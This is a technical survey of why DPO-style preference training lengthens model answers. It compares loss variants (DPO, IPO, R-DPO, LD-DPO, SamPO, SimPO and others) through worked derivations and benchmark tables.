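Longer chosen responses explain why DPO-trained models write longer answers, but they do not explain the size of the increase on their own. In HH, chosen responses that were 5% longer than rejected ones led to answers about twice as long.

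### Log-ratios summed over tokens

Lu and colleagues argue that the DPO loss adds a length bias of its own. The loss sums log-ratios over tokens, so a longer response has more terms that can change the margin.

Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training raises every token's log-ratio by 0.02, making each token about 2% more likely. The chosen response's log-ratio is then 8 and the rejected one's is 4, so the margin is 4, entirely because the chosen response is longer. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51. The IPO loss falls from 25 to 1, because the margin is now close to the target of 5. If the log-ratios are averaged over tokens instead of summed, both are 0.02 and the margin stays at zero.

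This example is deduced from the formulas, not measured, and it applies to any loss on summed log-ratios. IPO's target limits the gain. If the chosen response had 1,000 tokens, the same change would give a margin of 16, and IPO would push it down towards 5. Below the target, however, extra length still increases the margin, so the incentive to write longer responses remains. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, note that near the start of training, IPO's finite target changes the strength of the push on a pair but not its direction.

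If the 200-token response is the chosen one instead, the same rise of 0.02 per token gives a margin of −4. At the start of training every pair has equal weight, so the net benefit of a uniform rise is proportional to the average length gap between chosen and rejected responses. Without a gap, the gains and losses cancel, so summation can favour longer answers in this way only if the chosen responses are longer on average.

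Lu and colleagues are only partly right that pairs with long chosen responses get inflated margins and so contribute more to training. Such pairs do have more tokens to update, but DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, and at a margin of 4 it is a fifth below its starting value. Inflated margins would also lower the DPO loss, but *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that in 1,000 sampled pairs the loss was larger when the chosen response was the longer one. This is probably because DPO often makes both responses less likely. If every token's log-ratio falls by 0.02, the pair with the 400-token chosen response ends up with a margin of −4, and DPO then gives that pair more weight.

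Lu and colleagues also directly tested averaging log-ratios over tokens. They trained the 13B version of TÜLU 2 on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, and measured the length of its answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The mean length was 262 tokens before training and 372 after DPO. When they averaged the log-ratios per token and multiplied them by the mean length of the two responses to restore the scale, the mean answer length was 283 tokens, which removed about four-fifths of the increase in length. The length-controlled win rate was 14.5%, against 15.0% for DPO. SimPO, another preference loss, also averages over tokens.

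In the same comparison, an IPO model averaged 304 tokens, which fits the idea that a finite target reduces drift but doesn't stop it. This is weak evidence because the IPO model's length-controlled win rate was 8.3%, below the starting model's 10.0%. IPO may have lengthened answers less only because the model trained poorly in this run.

### Extrapolation beyond the training lengths

Preference training moves the policy in the direction that separates chosen responses from rejected ones, rather than training it to reproduce the chosen ones. β determines how far the policy moves. A small bias toward longer responses in the labels can therefore become a large one in the model's output.

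Ferrara and colleagues showed this with an attribute that has almost nothing to do with length. They ended each response in a dataset with a first name and simulated annotators who favoured names usually given to women. The average bias was about 1 in log-odds, enough for a response with a woman's name to win 73% of comparisons with otherwise equal responses. DPO raised the share of responses that a small Qwen model signed with a woman's name from half to 96%. Summing over tokens cannot explain this increase, because the names are all about the same length.

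A rough calculation extends the point to length. The optimal policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If rewards are small and the pairs come from the reference model, then

extra average length ≈ (average chosen length − average rejected length) / β

This holds whether raters like length itself or something that tends to come with it. The gaps that Park and colleagues measured give these estimates:

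| β | HH, gap of 3.9 tokens | TL;DR, gap of 2.7 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +8 tokens | +5 tokens |
| 0.1 | +39 tokens | +27 tokens |
| 0.05 | +78 tokens | +54 tokens |

Doubling the average length would take about 78 extra tokens in HH and 37 in TL;DR, so the estimates are of the right order of magnitude. They also grow as β shrinks, as the measured lengths did. They are deduced from a formula and are only approximate, because the formula is least accurate at small β, other models wrote many of the stored responses, and real training stops before it reaches the optimum. For IPO, the same calculation gives a quarter as much extra length as for DPO at the same β.

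The formula also applies to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, because the objective is the same. Park and colleagues note that models trained this way also lengthen their answers by far more than the length gap in the data. The reward models used there give each response a single score and do not sum log-ratios, so a model can exceed its training lengths without DPO's loss.

Park and colleagues looked for extrapolation in a DPO policy's implicit reward, which is β times a response's log-ratio. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on responses that the policy generated. Part of that correlation would appear even if training had not made the policy favour long answers. When a policy generates text, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative,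 so the sum tends to grow with length.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of regression on Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. Length explained more of the implied reward in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference. They suggest that a model relies on simple features such as length when its capacity is limited or it is held close to the reference. This is compatible with the finding that a small β gives longer answers, because a policy held close to its reference changes little overall, even though length can make up a larger share of the change.

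In a run on HH at β = 0.1, Park and colleagues found that answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Because the GPT-4 judge favours longer answers, they suspect that the early peak reflects length more than quality.

### R-DPO: a penalty on length

R-DPO, which Park and colleagues propose, subtracts α for every token from the reward. The derivation is otherwise the same as DPO's, and the loss becomes

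L = −log σ(βm + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens. The added term accounts for part of the label whenever the chosen response is longer, so the policy has less left to learn from that pair. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 200 tokens longer, the term is 2, and DPO's σ weight on the pair at the start of training drops from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88.

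On HH and TL;DR, R-DPO kept answer lengths much closer to the starting model's. The win rate against the dataset's chosen responses rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. R-DPO models at low β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR. This is a good result under a judge that favours length. Those models had also moved further from the reference model, so the length penalty let them learn more without making their answers longer.

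R-DPO's length penalty is easy to set too high. When Ferrara and colleagues trained on MultiPref with α = 0.005, R-DPO removed 77% of the length DPO had added on a 0.5B model and 89% on an 8B model. But the implied reward favoured shorter responses too strongly, and it predicted annotators' choices less well when the two responses differed greatly in length. At α = 0.02, the 0.5B model's answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half the starting length, and the share with Markdown formatting rose from 58% to 70%.

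A length penalty also doesn't prevent other kinds of overtraining. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that with R-DPO, the win rate still fell once the policy had moved far from the reference model. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), adding R-DPO to repeated rounds of DPO shortened answers by only about 6%.

### LD-DPO: a discount on excess tokens

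Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, change how much the extra tokens of the longer response count. Let T be the length of the shorter response in the pair. LD-DPO replaces a response's log-probability under the policy with

Σ (log-probabilities of tokens 1 to T) + λ · Σ (log-probabilities of the tokens after T)

The discount is α in the paper, but this report uses λ to avoid confusion with R-DPO's penalty. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary DPO, while λ = 0 excludes all tokens beyond the shorter response's length. In the example with responses of 400 and 200 tokens, a uniform rise of 0.02 per token gives a margin of 4 under DPO, 2 at λ = 0.5 and 0 at λ = 0.

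The best λ was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. Ignoring the extra tokens entirely was never best, which suggests they carry some useful information about quality. Liu and colleagues think more capable models need the extra tokens down-weighted less because these models learn more from the content.

### SamPO: equal numbers of tokens

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, counts the same number of tokens on both sides. It draws T tokens at random from each response, where T is again the shorter length, and computes

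m = Σ (log-ratios of the T sampled chosen tokens) − Σ (log-ratios of the T sampled rejected tokens)

SamPO keeps every token of the shorter response. In the example, it samples 200 of the chosen response's 400 tokens, so each side adds up to 4 and the margin is zero. Unlike LD-DPO, which singles out the end of the longer response, SamPO samples from all of it.

On TÜLU 2 13B, SamPO reduced the average answer from DPO's 372 tokens to 339 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.0% to 17.6%. This removed only 30% of the increase in length, far less than averaging did, although both methods cancel a uniform rise. With Pythia 2.8B on HH, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and beat the starting model's 83% of the time, while DPO's averaged 250 tokens and won 74% of the time. On TL;DR, SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54.

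Later tests of SamPO also gave mixed results. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that SamPO produced longer answers than DPO, by 36 tokens on the 0.5B model and 5 on the 8B model. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's question-answering experiment, SamPO's answers shrank to two words. Equalising the token counts does not change which responses are labelled as preferred, so SamPO cannot by itself guarantee a stable length.

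Liu and colleagues compared all three corrections on UltraFeedback. The table gives average tokens and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 452 tokens, 23.5% | 326 tokens, 38.3% | 373 tokens, 34.1% |
| DPO | 487 tokens, 25.5% | 393 tokens, 40.2% | 437 tokens, 35.6% |
| R-DPO | 461 tokens, 26.3% | 318 tokens, 41.1% | 365 tokens, 38.9% |
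| SamPO | 484 tokens, 26.1% | 368 tokens, 40.8% | 399 tokens, 37.1% |
| LD-DPO | 449 tokens, 28.2% | 308 tokens, 44.0% | 356 tokens, 40.9% |

LD-DPO has the shortest answers and the highest win rate in every column. Its answers are shorter than the starting model's, so it more than reverses the lengthening caused by DPO. Its lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of LD-DPO's λ but report only one α for R-DPO. Gaps of about a point between the other methods could easily be due to chance.

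The drift also varies with the setup. In this table DPO adds 67 tokens to Llama 3 8B Instruct, but Lu and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset and found almost no change, from 421 to 422 tokens. DPO lengthened the answers of Qwen2 7B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 but shortened them on MT-Bench, from 359 tokens to 321.

### Whether shorter chosen responses offset longer ones

Every preference dataset contains some pairs in which the chosen response is the shorter one. Liu and colleagues argue that these pairs do not cancel the effect of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. DPO makes a long response more likely when it is chosen, but when the long response is rejected, DPO mainly makes it less likely, which need not make the short one more likely.

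They support this with a calculation. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen response's probability, divided by the derivative with respect to the rejected one's, has magnitude

π(rejected) / π(chosen)

Longer responses have much lower probabilities, so DPO appears to concentrate on whichever response is longer.

The formula is correct, but it does not support the conclusion. Training adjusts the model's weights, which affect the loss through the log-probabilities. The two derivatives of the loss with respect to these log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign. If the ratio of probabilities governed training, the imbalance would be absurdly large, because at a probability of 0.5 per token, a 400-token response is about 10⁶⁰ times less likely than a 200-token one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) makes a similar claim about log-probabilities,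 for which it is false.

Liu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than the calculation. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO gave answers averaging 393 tokens. Discounting only the excess tokens of chosen responses cut this to 352, discounting only those of rejected responses cut it to 351, and discounting both cut it to 308. The drop to 351 is surprising because, if pushing down long rejected responses had kept answers short, pushing them down less should have made answers longer.

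One possible explanation is that lowering the probability of a whole response also lowers the probability of the token that ends it, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. Yamamoto and Kawahara saw an extreme version of this with a method that reverses the labels on many pairs. The model repeated itself endlessly until they left the end token out of the log-ratios. LD-DPO may weaken the same effect because it gives less weight to the end of the longer response. Neither paper tests this explanation for ordinary DPO.

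Training only on pairs with shorter chosen responses can sharply lower a model's benchmark scores. Lu and colleagues trained TÜLU 2 13B on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was always shorter. The model averaged 40.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.0% after training on an equal number of pairs with longer chosen responses. It scored only 6% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Training on the shorter-chosen pairs with SamPO gave an average of 49.7%, so the summed log-ratios probably caused much of the drop.

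Short chosen responses can therefore change a model greatly, although benchmark scores do not measure whether its answers became shorter. When the data contains both short and long chosen responses, the short ones may only partly offset the long ones. The discounting experiment is the best evidence for this.

### Labels or loss as the main cause

By 2025 researchers had not settled which cause matters more. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) traces long answers to a bias in the training data but adds that DPO's own optimisation may contribute. Ferrara and colleagues' 2026 experiments on MultiPref come closest to separating the two, because they correct for the annotators' bias and leave the summed log-ratios alone. Their loss is

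L = −log σ(βm + θ(δ_w − δ_l))

Here δ_w is 1 if the chosen response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, δ_l is 1 if the rejected response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the chosen one, and 0 otherwise. The number θ is the annotators' shared bias towards long responses. The added term resembles R-DPO's, but training estimates θ from the votes, whereas developers set R-DPO's α by hand.

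Ordinary DPO lengthened answers from 289 tokens to 385 on the 0.5B model and from 310 to 378 on the 8B model. Modelling the labels' bias toward longer answers removed 45% to 51% of the increase, so about half of it came from a preference that a single yes-or-no measure of length can capture. The rest could come from pairs with smaller length differences, from long answers that were better, or from the loss. SamPO, which targets the loss, did not reduce length on this data.

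One comparison suggests a cause specific to length. The same annotators favoured Markdown formatting almost exactly as strongly as length. On the 0.5B model, DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens but raised the share of formatted answers by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the variation between runs. Summed log-ratios might explain the difference, since they reward length but not formatting. However, the researchers adjusted the formatting figure for answer length, and a token count is hard to compare with a percentage.

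The evidence favours the preference labels as the main cause, because changing or correcting them changes how far response length drifts. The KL-penalised objective then magnifies the labels' bias towards length, more so when β is small. Summing log-probabilities over tokens probably adds to the effect, but methods that correct for it have had inconsistent results.

Preference labels also cannot show how much of the added length is a fault. Ferrara and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from the labels alone whether longer answers are better or every annotator is equally biased towards them, because both cases produce the same probabilities for every judgment. Their method leaves the choice to the developer and by default keeps the reference model's tendency towards long or short answers.

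## One round of training on the same data: DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO

DPO and IPO belong to a larger family of losses that train on the same stored preference pairs. In the fullest 2024 comparison, SimPO, which averages over tokens and uses no reference model, ranked well ahead of DPO, and DPO ranked ahead of IPO. When researchers later tuned each loss over a wider range of settings, most of the differences between DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO disappeared. Much of the earlier ranking therefore seems to reflect how researchers trained each loss.

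### The losses in one notation

Let s be the log-probability of a whole response under the policy, a its average per token, and ρ the response's log-ratio. The subscripts w and l mark the chosen and rejected responses, and the margin m is ρ_w − ρ_l. The table covers the nine losses that *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Reference model | Sum or average over tokens | Does the push on the margin stop? |
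|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | Yes | Sum | No, it fades |
| R-DPO | DPO plus a length penalty | Yes | Sum | No, it fades |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2β))² | Yes | Sum in the IPO paper, average in some software | Yes, at 1/(2β), and it reverses beyond |
| KTO | −σ(βρ_w − z) − σ(z − βρ_l) | Yes | Sum | No, it fades |
| SLiC | max(0, δ − s_w + s_l) − λs_w | No | Sum | The ranking term stops once s_w − s_l reaches δ |
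| CPO | −log σ(βs_w − βs_l) − λs_w | No | Sum | No |
| RRHF | max(0, a_l − a_w) − λs_w | No | Average in the ranking term | The ranking term stops once a_w exceeds a_l |
| ORPO | −a_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l) | No | Average | No |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | No | Average | No, it fades |

The difference s_w − s_l equals the margin plus the reference model's value of that difference, which is fixed. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) therefore still raises the margin, but its target for s_w − s_l doesn't depend on where the pair started. In the earlier example, where the chosen response starts with a log-probability 8 lower than the rejected one's, IPO at β = 0.1 stops before the ranking is correct. With δ = 1, SLiC's ranking term keeps raising the margin until it reaches 9, which is enough to correct the ranking. SLiC also has a supervised term, −λs_w, which pushes up the probability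 of the chosen response without a stopping point. Another version of SLiC uses log-ratios instead, giving max(0, 1 − βm). This loss stops raising the margin at 1/β, twice IPO's target, and doesn't push larger margins back down.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) scores each response separately against a threshold z, which is β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It needs only a good or bad label for each response, so it can also train on unpaired data. Its push is strongest when βρ is near z and weakens on both sides. If the log-ratio of a chosen response has fallen far below the threshold, KTO barely pushes it back up. DPO pushes such a pair at nearly full strength, and IPO pushes harder the further the log-ratio falls. This difference should make KTO less sensitive to mislabelled pairs. Meng and colleagues print the second KTO term with a plus sign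 in their table, which would make rejected responses more likely. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the sign used here.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) converts the average log-probability a into a per-token probability, p = exp(a), and compares the log-odds, o = log(p/(1 − p)), of the chosen and rejected responses. If p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. The loss also includes −a_w, the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, so ORPO can train a model that has had no chat training.

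SimPO (simple preference optimisation) directly compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is close to what guides generation. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of their training pairs. They describe γ as a target margin and compare it to IPO's, but unlike IPO, SimPO never stops or reverses its push to widen the gap between the responses. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight on that push is 0.73 when the two averages are equal, 0.5 when the chosen response leads by 0.5, and 0.05 when it leads by 2.

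### The SimPO comparison

Meng and colleagues trained four starting models with each of the nine losses. The two Base models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 chat conversations. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback. The two Instruct models were the chat versions that Mistral and Meta had released. Each Instruct model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a preference model, picked the best and worst as the pair.

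They report the best result for each loss after a search:

| Loss | Settings searched | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, KTO | β of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 | 3 |
| CPO | β of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, with λ = 1 | 3 |
| IPO | β of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 | 4 |
| ORPO | λ of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 | 4 |
| RRHF | λ of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 10 | 4 |
| R-DPO | DPO's three β values, with α of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 | 12 |
| SimPO | β of 2 or 2.5, with six values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6 | 12 |
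| SLiC | four values of λ and four of δ | 16 |

Each cell in the next table gives the AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate, raw win rate and average answer length in characters.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4%, 6.2%, 914 | 17.1%, 14.7%, 1,676 | 6.2%, 4.6%, 1,082 | 26.0%, 25.3%, 1,920 |
| DPO | 15.1%, 12.5%, 1,477 | 26.8%, 24.9%, 1,808 | 18.2%, 15.5%, 1,585 | 40.3%, 37.9%, 1,883 |
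| IPO | 11.8%, 9.4%, 1,380 | 20.3%, 20.3%, 2,024 | 14.4%, 14.2%, 1,856 | 35.6%, 35.6%, 1,983 |
| KTO | 13.1%, 9.1%, 1,144 | 24.5%, 23.6%, 1,901 | 14.2%, 12.4%, 1,646 | 33.1%, 31.8%, 1,909 |
| ORPO | 14.7%, 12.2%, 1,475 | 24.5%, 24.9%, 2,022 | 12.2%, 10.6%, 1,628 | 28.5%, 27.4%, 1,888 |
| R-DPO | 17.4%, 12.8%, 1,335 | 27.3%, 24.5%, 1,784 | 17.6%, 14.4%, 1,529 | 41.1%, 37.8%, 1,854 |
| SimPO | 21.5%, 20.8%, 1,868 | 32.1%, 34.8%, 2,193 | 22.0%, 20.3%, 1,795 | 44.7%, 40.5%, 1,825 |
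| SLiC | 10.9%, 8.9%, 1,525 | 24.1%, 24.6%, 2,088 | 12.1%, 10.1%, 1,540 | 26.9%, 27.5%, 1,977 |
| RRHF | 11.6%, 10.2%, 1,630 | 25.3%, 24.8%, 1,927 | 10.8%, 8.1%, 1,186 | 31.3%, 28.4%, 1,805 |
| CPO | 9.8%, 8.9%, 1,827 | 23.8%, 28.8%, 3,245 | 12.3%, 13.7%, 2,495 | 28.9%, 32.2%, 2,166 |

The paper's main table and its appendix label the Llama-3-Base results for SLiC, RRHF and CPO differently. The table above follows the appendix, which also gives response lengths and shows long answers for CPO, as on the other models.

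On AlpacaEval 2, DPO beats IPO from every starting model, by 3.3 to 6.5 points on the length-controlled win rate and 1.3 to 4.6 points on the raw win rate. Each raw rate has a sampling error of about one point, so the smallest lead, 1.3 points on Llama-3-Base, could be chance.

The order changes on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 difficult technical prompts and doesn't correct for length. Starting from Llama-3-Base, IPO won 17.8% of comparisons and DPO won 15.9%, but the confidence intervals overlap. IPO's answers were also 8% longer. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored answers out of 10, IPO scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than DPO on the two Instruct models. Meng and colleagues think such small differences may be random.

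Despite its finite target, IPO did not consistently produce shorter answers than DPO. Its answers were 7% shorter on Mistral-Base but 5% to 17% longer on the other three models. In Lu and colleagues' run on TÜLU 2 13B, IPO's answers were shorter than DPO's, so the evidence that IPO limits length drift after one round is inconsistent.

The change in response length depended more on the starting point than on the loss. Every loss made the two Base models' answers longer, by 10% to 131%. For Llama-3-Instruct, the changes ranged from −6% to +13%. These smaller changes could be due to that model's extensive earlier chat training or to the use of its own responses in the preference pairs.

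R-DPO's answers were 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher. The penalty shortened answers surprisingly little, given that even the smallest value in the search, 0.05 per token, is above the 0.02 that more than halved answer lengths in Ferrara and colleagues' small model. The two teams may have scaled the penalty differently.

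### SimPO's lead and answer length

SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate from all four starting models, 3.6 to 4.8 points above the next best loss. Its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's on three of the models and 3% shorter on Llama-3-Instruct. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO makes little use of length, on the grounds that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. On Mistral-Instruct, however, the length-controlled rate is 2.7 points lower than the raw rate.

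Comparing the raw and length-controlled rates gives only weak evidence, because the length correction usually raises the score of any model whose answers are shorter than the baseline's. In the table, the raw rate is below the length-controlled rate until answers reach about 2,000 characters, whichever loss is used. SimPO's lead over DPO on the length-controlled rate is better evidence that its advantage is not just due to length.

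Averaging over tokens is the more important of SimPO's two features. Replacing the averages with sums lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct, while setting γ to zero lowered it by only 4.7 and 1.2 points. Without averaging, responses became 26% longer on Mistral-Base but 6% shorter on Mistral-Instruct, so averaging raised the win rate more reliably than it reduced length. This result does not apply directly to DPO, because long responses have low probabilities under both the policy and the reference model, and DPO's log-ratio therefore already cancels much of the effect of length on s.

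On Llama-3-Instruct, the losses that raised the win rate most also lowered math accuracy most. The starting model solved 68.7% of the school math problems in GSM8K. After training with SimPO, R-DPO or DPO, which had the three highest length-controlled win rates, it solved 44% to 51%. It solved 57% to 58% after IPO or KTO, which ranked in the middle on win rate, and 65% to 67% after the remaining losses. The pattern is much less clear on the other models, but it suggests that the losses differed partly in how far their settings moved the policy from the starting model.

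### Summed and averaged versions of IPO

IPO has two versions with the same formula. The IPO paper sums each log-ratio over the whole response, while TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, averages it over tokens. The TRL documentation for a related method, TPO, lists an "ipo" option that computes the loss on length-normalised log-probabilities, while the default DPO-style option uses sums. The IPO paper's proof that the optimal policy minimises the loss uses whole-response log-ratios, so it does not cover the averaged version.

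The same β has very different effects in the two versions. At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5. For two responses of 300 tokens, the summed version reaches this target when the chosen response's log-ratio is about 0.017 higher per token. The averaged version reaches it when the gap is 5 per token, or 1,500 when summed. The two targets match on these responses if β is 300 times as large in the averaged version. Even then, the two versions treat pairs of unequal length differently, because only averaging removes the advantage of having more tokens.

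Most experiments do not state whether they used the summed or the averaged version of IPO. Meng and colleagues print the summed formula, but their results fit the averaged version better. Hu, Kong and colleagues reran DPO and IPO from the same Llama-3-Base starting model with the settings that had worked best for Meng and colleagues. For IPO this was β = 0.5, which gives a target margin of 1. With sums, IPO would stop once training had multiplied the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one by 2.7, a very small change for a loss that more than doubled the win rate. With averages, the same target is equivalent to a summed margin of 300 for 300-token responses.

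The rerun gave length-controlled win rates of 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO, close to the original 18.2% and 14.4%. The rerun's raw win rates were 14.6% and 11.2%. DPO's lead is therefore reproducible at these settings. The rerun tested no other settings, so it cannot show whether either loss could do better.

### A wider search

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched hyperparameters much more widely. They trained the same supervised fine-tuned model for one epoch with each of eight losses, trying at least six values of β per loss, usually with three or four learning rates. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days.

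Their version of ORPO differs from the one in the SimPO comparison. They removed the supervised term, since the model had already had supervised training, and added a β inside the remaining ranking term. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B using only UltraFeedback, ORPO with its supervised term reached a length-controlled win rate of at most 14.8%, while separate supervised training followed by the ranking term alone reached 24.1%. In the main 8B setup, tuning β added 3.5 points.

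Gorbatovski and colleagues sort the eight losses into pairwise and pointwise groups. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) also push each response's score up or down on its own. The table gives each loss's best results: length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, a GPT-4o judge's verdicts on 500 Reddit summaries, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

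| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | TL;DR summaries, 3B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 10.3% | 35.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% | 91.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 10.6% | 27.7% | 91.6% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 10.7% | 28.3% | 90.2% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 10.4% | 23.2% | 92.6% | 30.8% |
| NCA (pointwise) | 10.3% | 23.2% | 91.8% | 30.8% |
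| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 10.6% | 23.2% | 91.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 10.6% | 20.8% | 87.2% | 30.8% |

IPO does as well as DPO here. Its length-controlled win rate is 1.4 points higher than DPO's on the 8B model and 0.2 points lower on the 3B model, and each figure has a standard error of up to 0.8 points. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of the eight losses, 24.5%, and its raw win rate was 21.8%.

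Reporting the best of many runs favours losses whose results vary a lot. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each loss's three best settings on the 8B model, IPO scored 27.1%, SimPO 27.0%, DPO 26.2% and ORPO 25.7%. ORPO ranked first of the four by its best run but last by this average, so the order within the group means little.

Some differences remained on Arena-Hard. When training started from Mistral 7B, SimPO won 22.3% of comparisons and IPO won 15.9%, a gap well outside the confidence intervals. SimPO also came first when training started from Llama 3.1 8B, with 21.5% against 19.1% for IPO and 19.0% for DPO, but those intervals overlap. Arena-Hard does not correct for length, so longer answers may account for part of SimPO's lead.

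### Why tuned DPO and IPO behave alike

Gorbatovski and colleagues used the summed version of IPO. Its best β was 0.001 on all three UltraFeedback models, which gives a target margin of 500. DPO's best β was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, far below the 0.1 that many experiments use.

At such small values of β, DPO and IPO are nearly the same loss. When a pair's margin reaches 100, DPO at β = 0.003 still pushes with 85% of its starting strength, and IPO at β = 0.001 with 80%. A margin of 100 is a large change, about 0.33 per token for 300-token responses. One epoch of training may never bring most pairs near the margin where IPO stops pushing, and in that case this stopping point, IPO's defining feature, has almost no effect.

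The formulas also imply that DPO's best β should be about four times IPO's. When the margin m is small, DPO's gradient with respect to m shrinks in proportion to 1 − βm/2 and IPO's in proportion to 1 − 2βm, and these match when DPO's β is four times IPO's. The best values differed by a factor of three on Llama 3.1 8B, five on Mistral 7B and ten on the 3B model. The first two are close to four, given how few values the search covered.

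SimPO fits the same pattern. It divides a response's log-probability by its length, so for a 300-token response, β = 1 is equivalent to about 0.0033 on the summed log-probability that DPO uses. SimPO's best β was 1 on Llama 3.1 8B and 2 on Mistral 7B, equivalent to 0.0033 and 0.0067, which are close to DPO's 0.003 and 0.005. After tuning, the gradients of all three losses on typical pairs weaken slowly.

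### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest difference that remained after tuning was between the pairwise and pointwise losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points higher on length-controlled win rate. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, this split gave the largest gap on all four measures for that model. One of those measures was MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5 as the judge, so the result does not depend on a GPT-4 judge.

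Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between prompts. For example, every response to one prompt may have a high score and every response to another a low one. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so it does not train the model to remove differences between prompts. A pointwise loss pushes chosen responses above a fixed level and rejected ones below it on every prompt, so it uses part of the model's capacity to remove differences unrelated to which response is better.

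Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on tiny neural networks trained to rank artificial pairs, with 1,000 runs per setting. All losses ranked the pairs equally well when prompts did not differ. When prompts did differ, pairwise losses ranked more pairs correctly in networks of intermediate size, but there was little or no gap in the smallest and largest networks. They argue that real tasks follow the same pattern, with a gap only at intermediate difficulty.

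This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the paper has no separate measure of difficulty. It labels summarisation easy and chat hard for the 3B model after the two groups had performed alike on both. The mathematics results are better evidence for the gap itself, since a program checks the answers and neither length nor a judge's preferences can affect the scores. On Qwen 2.5 14B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, though SimPO did so by only half a point.

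### Training with and without supervised fine-tuning

Saeidi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, using a β of 0.1 and the same learning rate throughout. They compared three starting points: the pretrained model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and the released chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4 scored the models' MT-Bench answers from 0 to 10.

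| Loss | Pretrained model | After supervised fine-tuning | Released chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.92 | 6.75 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 3.11 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 6.10 | 6.65 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 6.06 | 6.40 | 7.08 |

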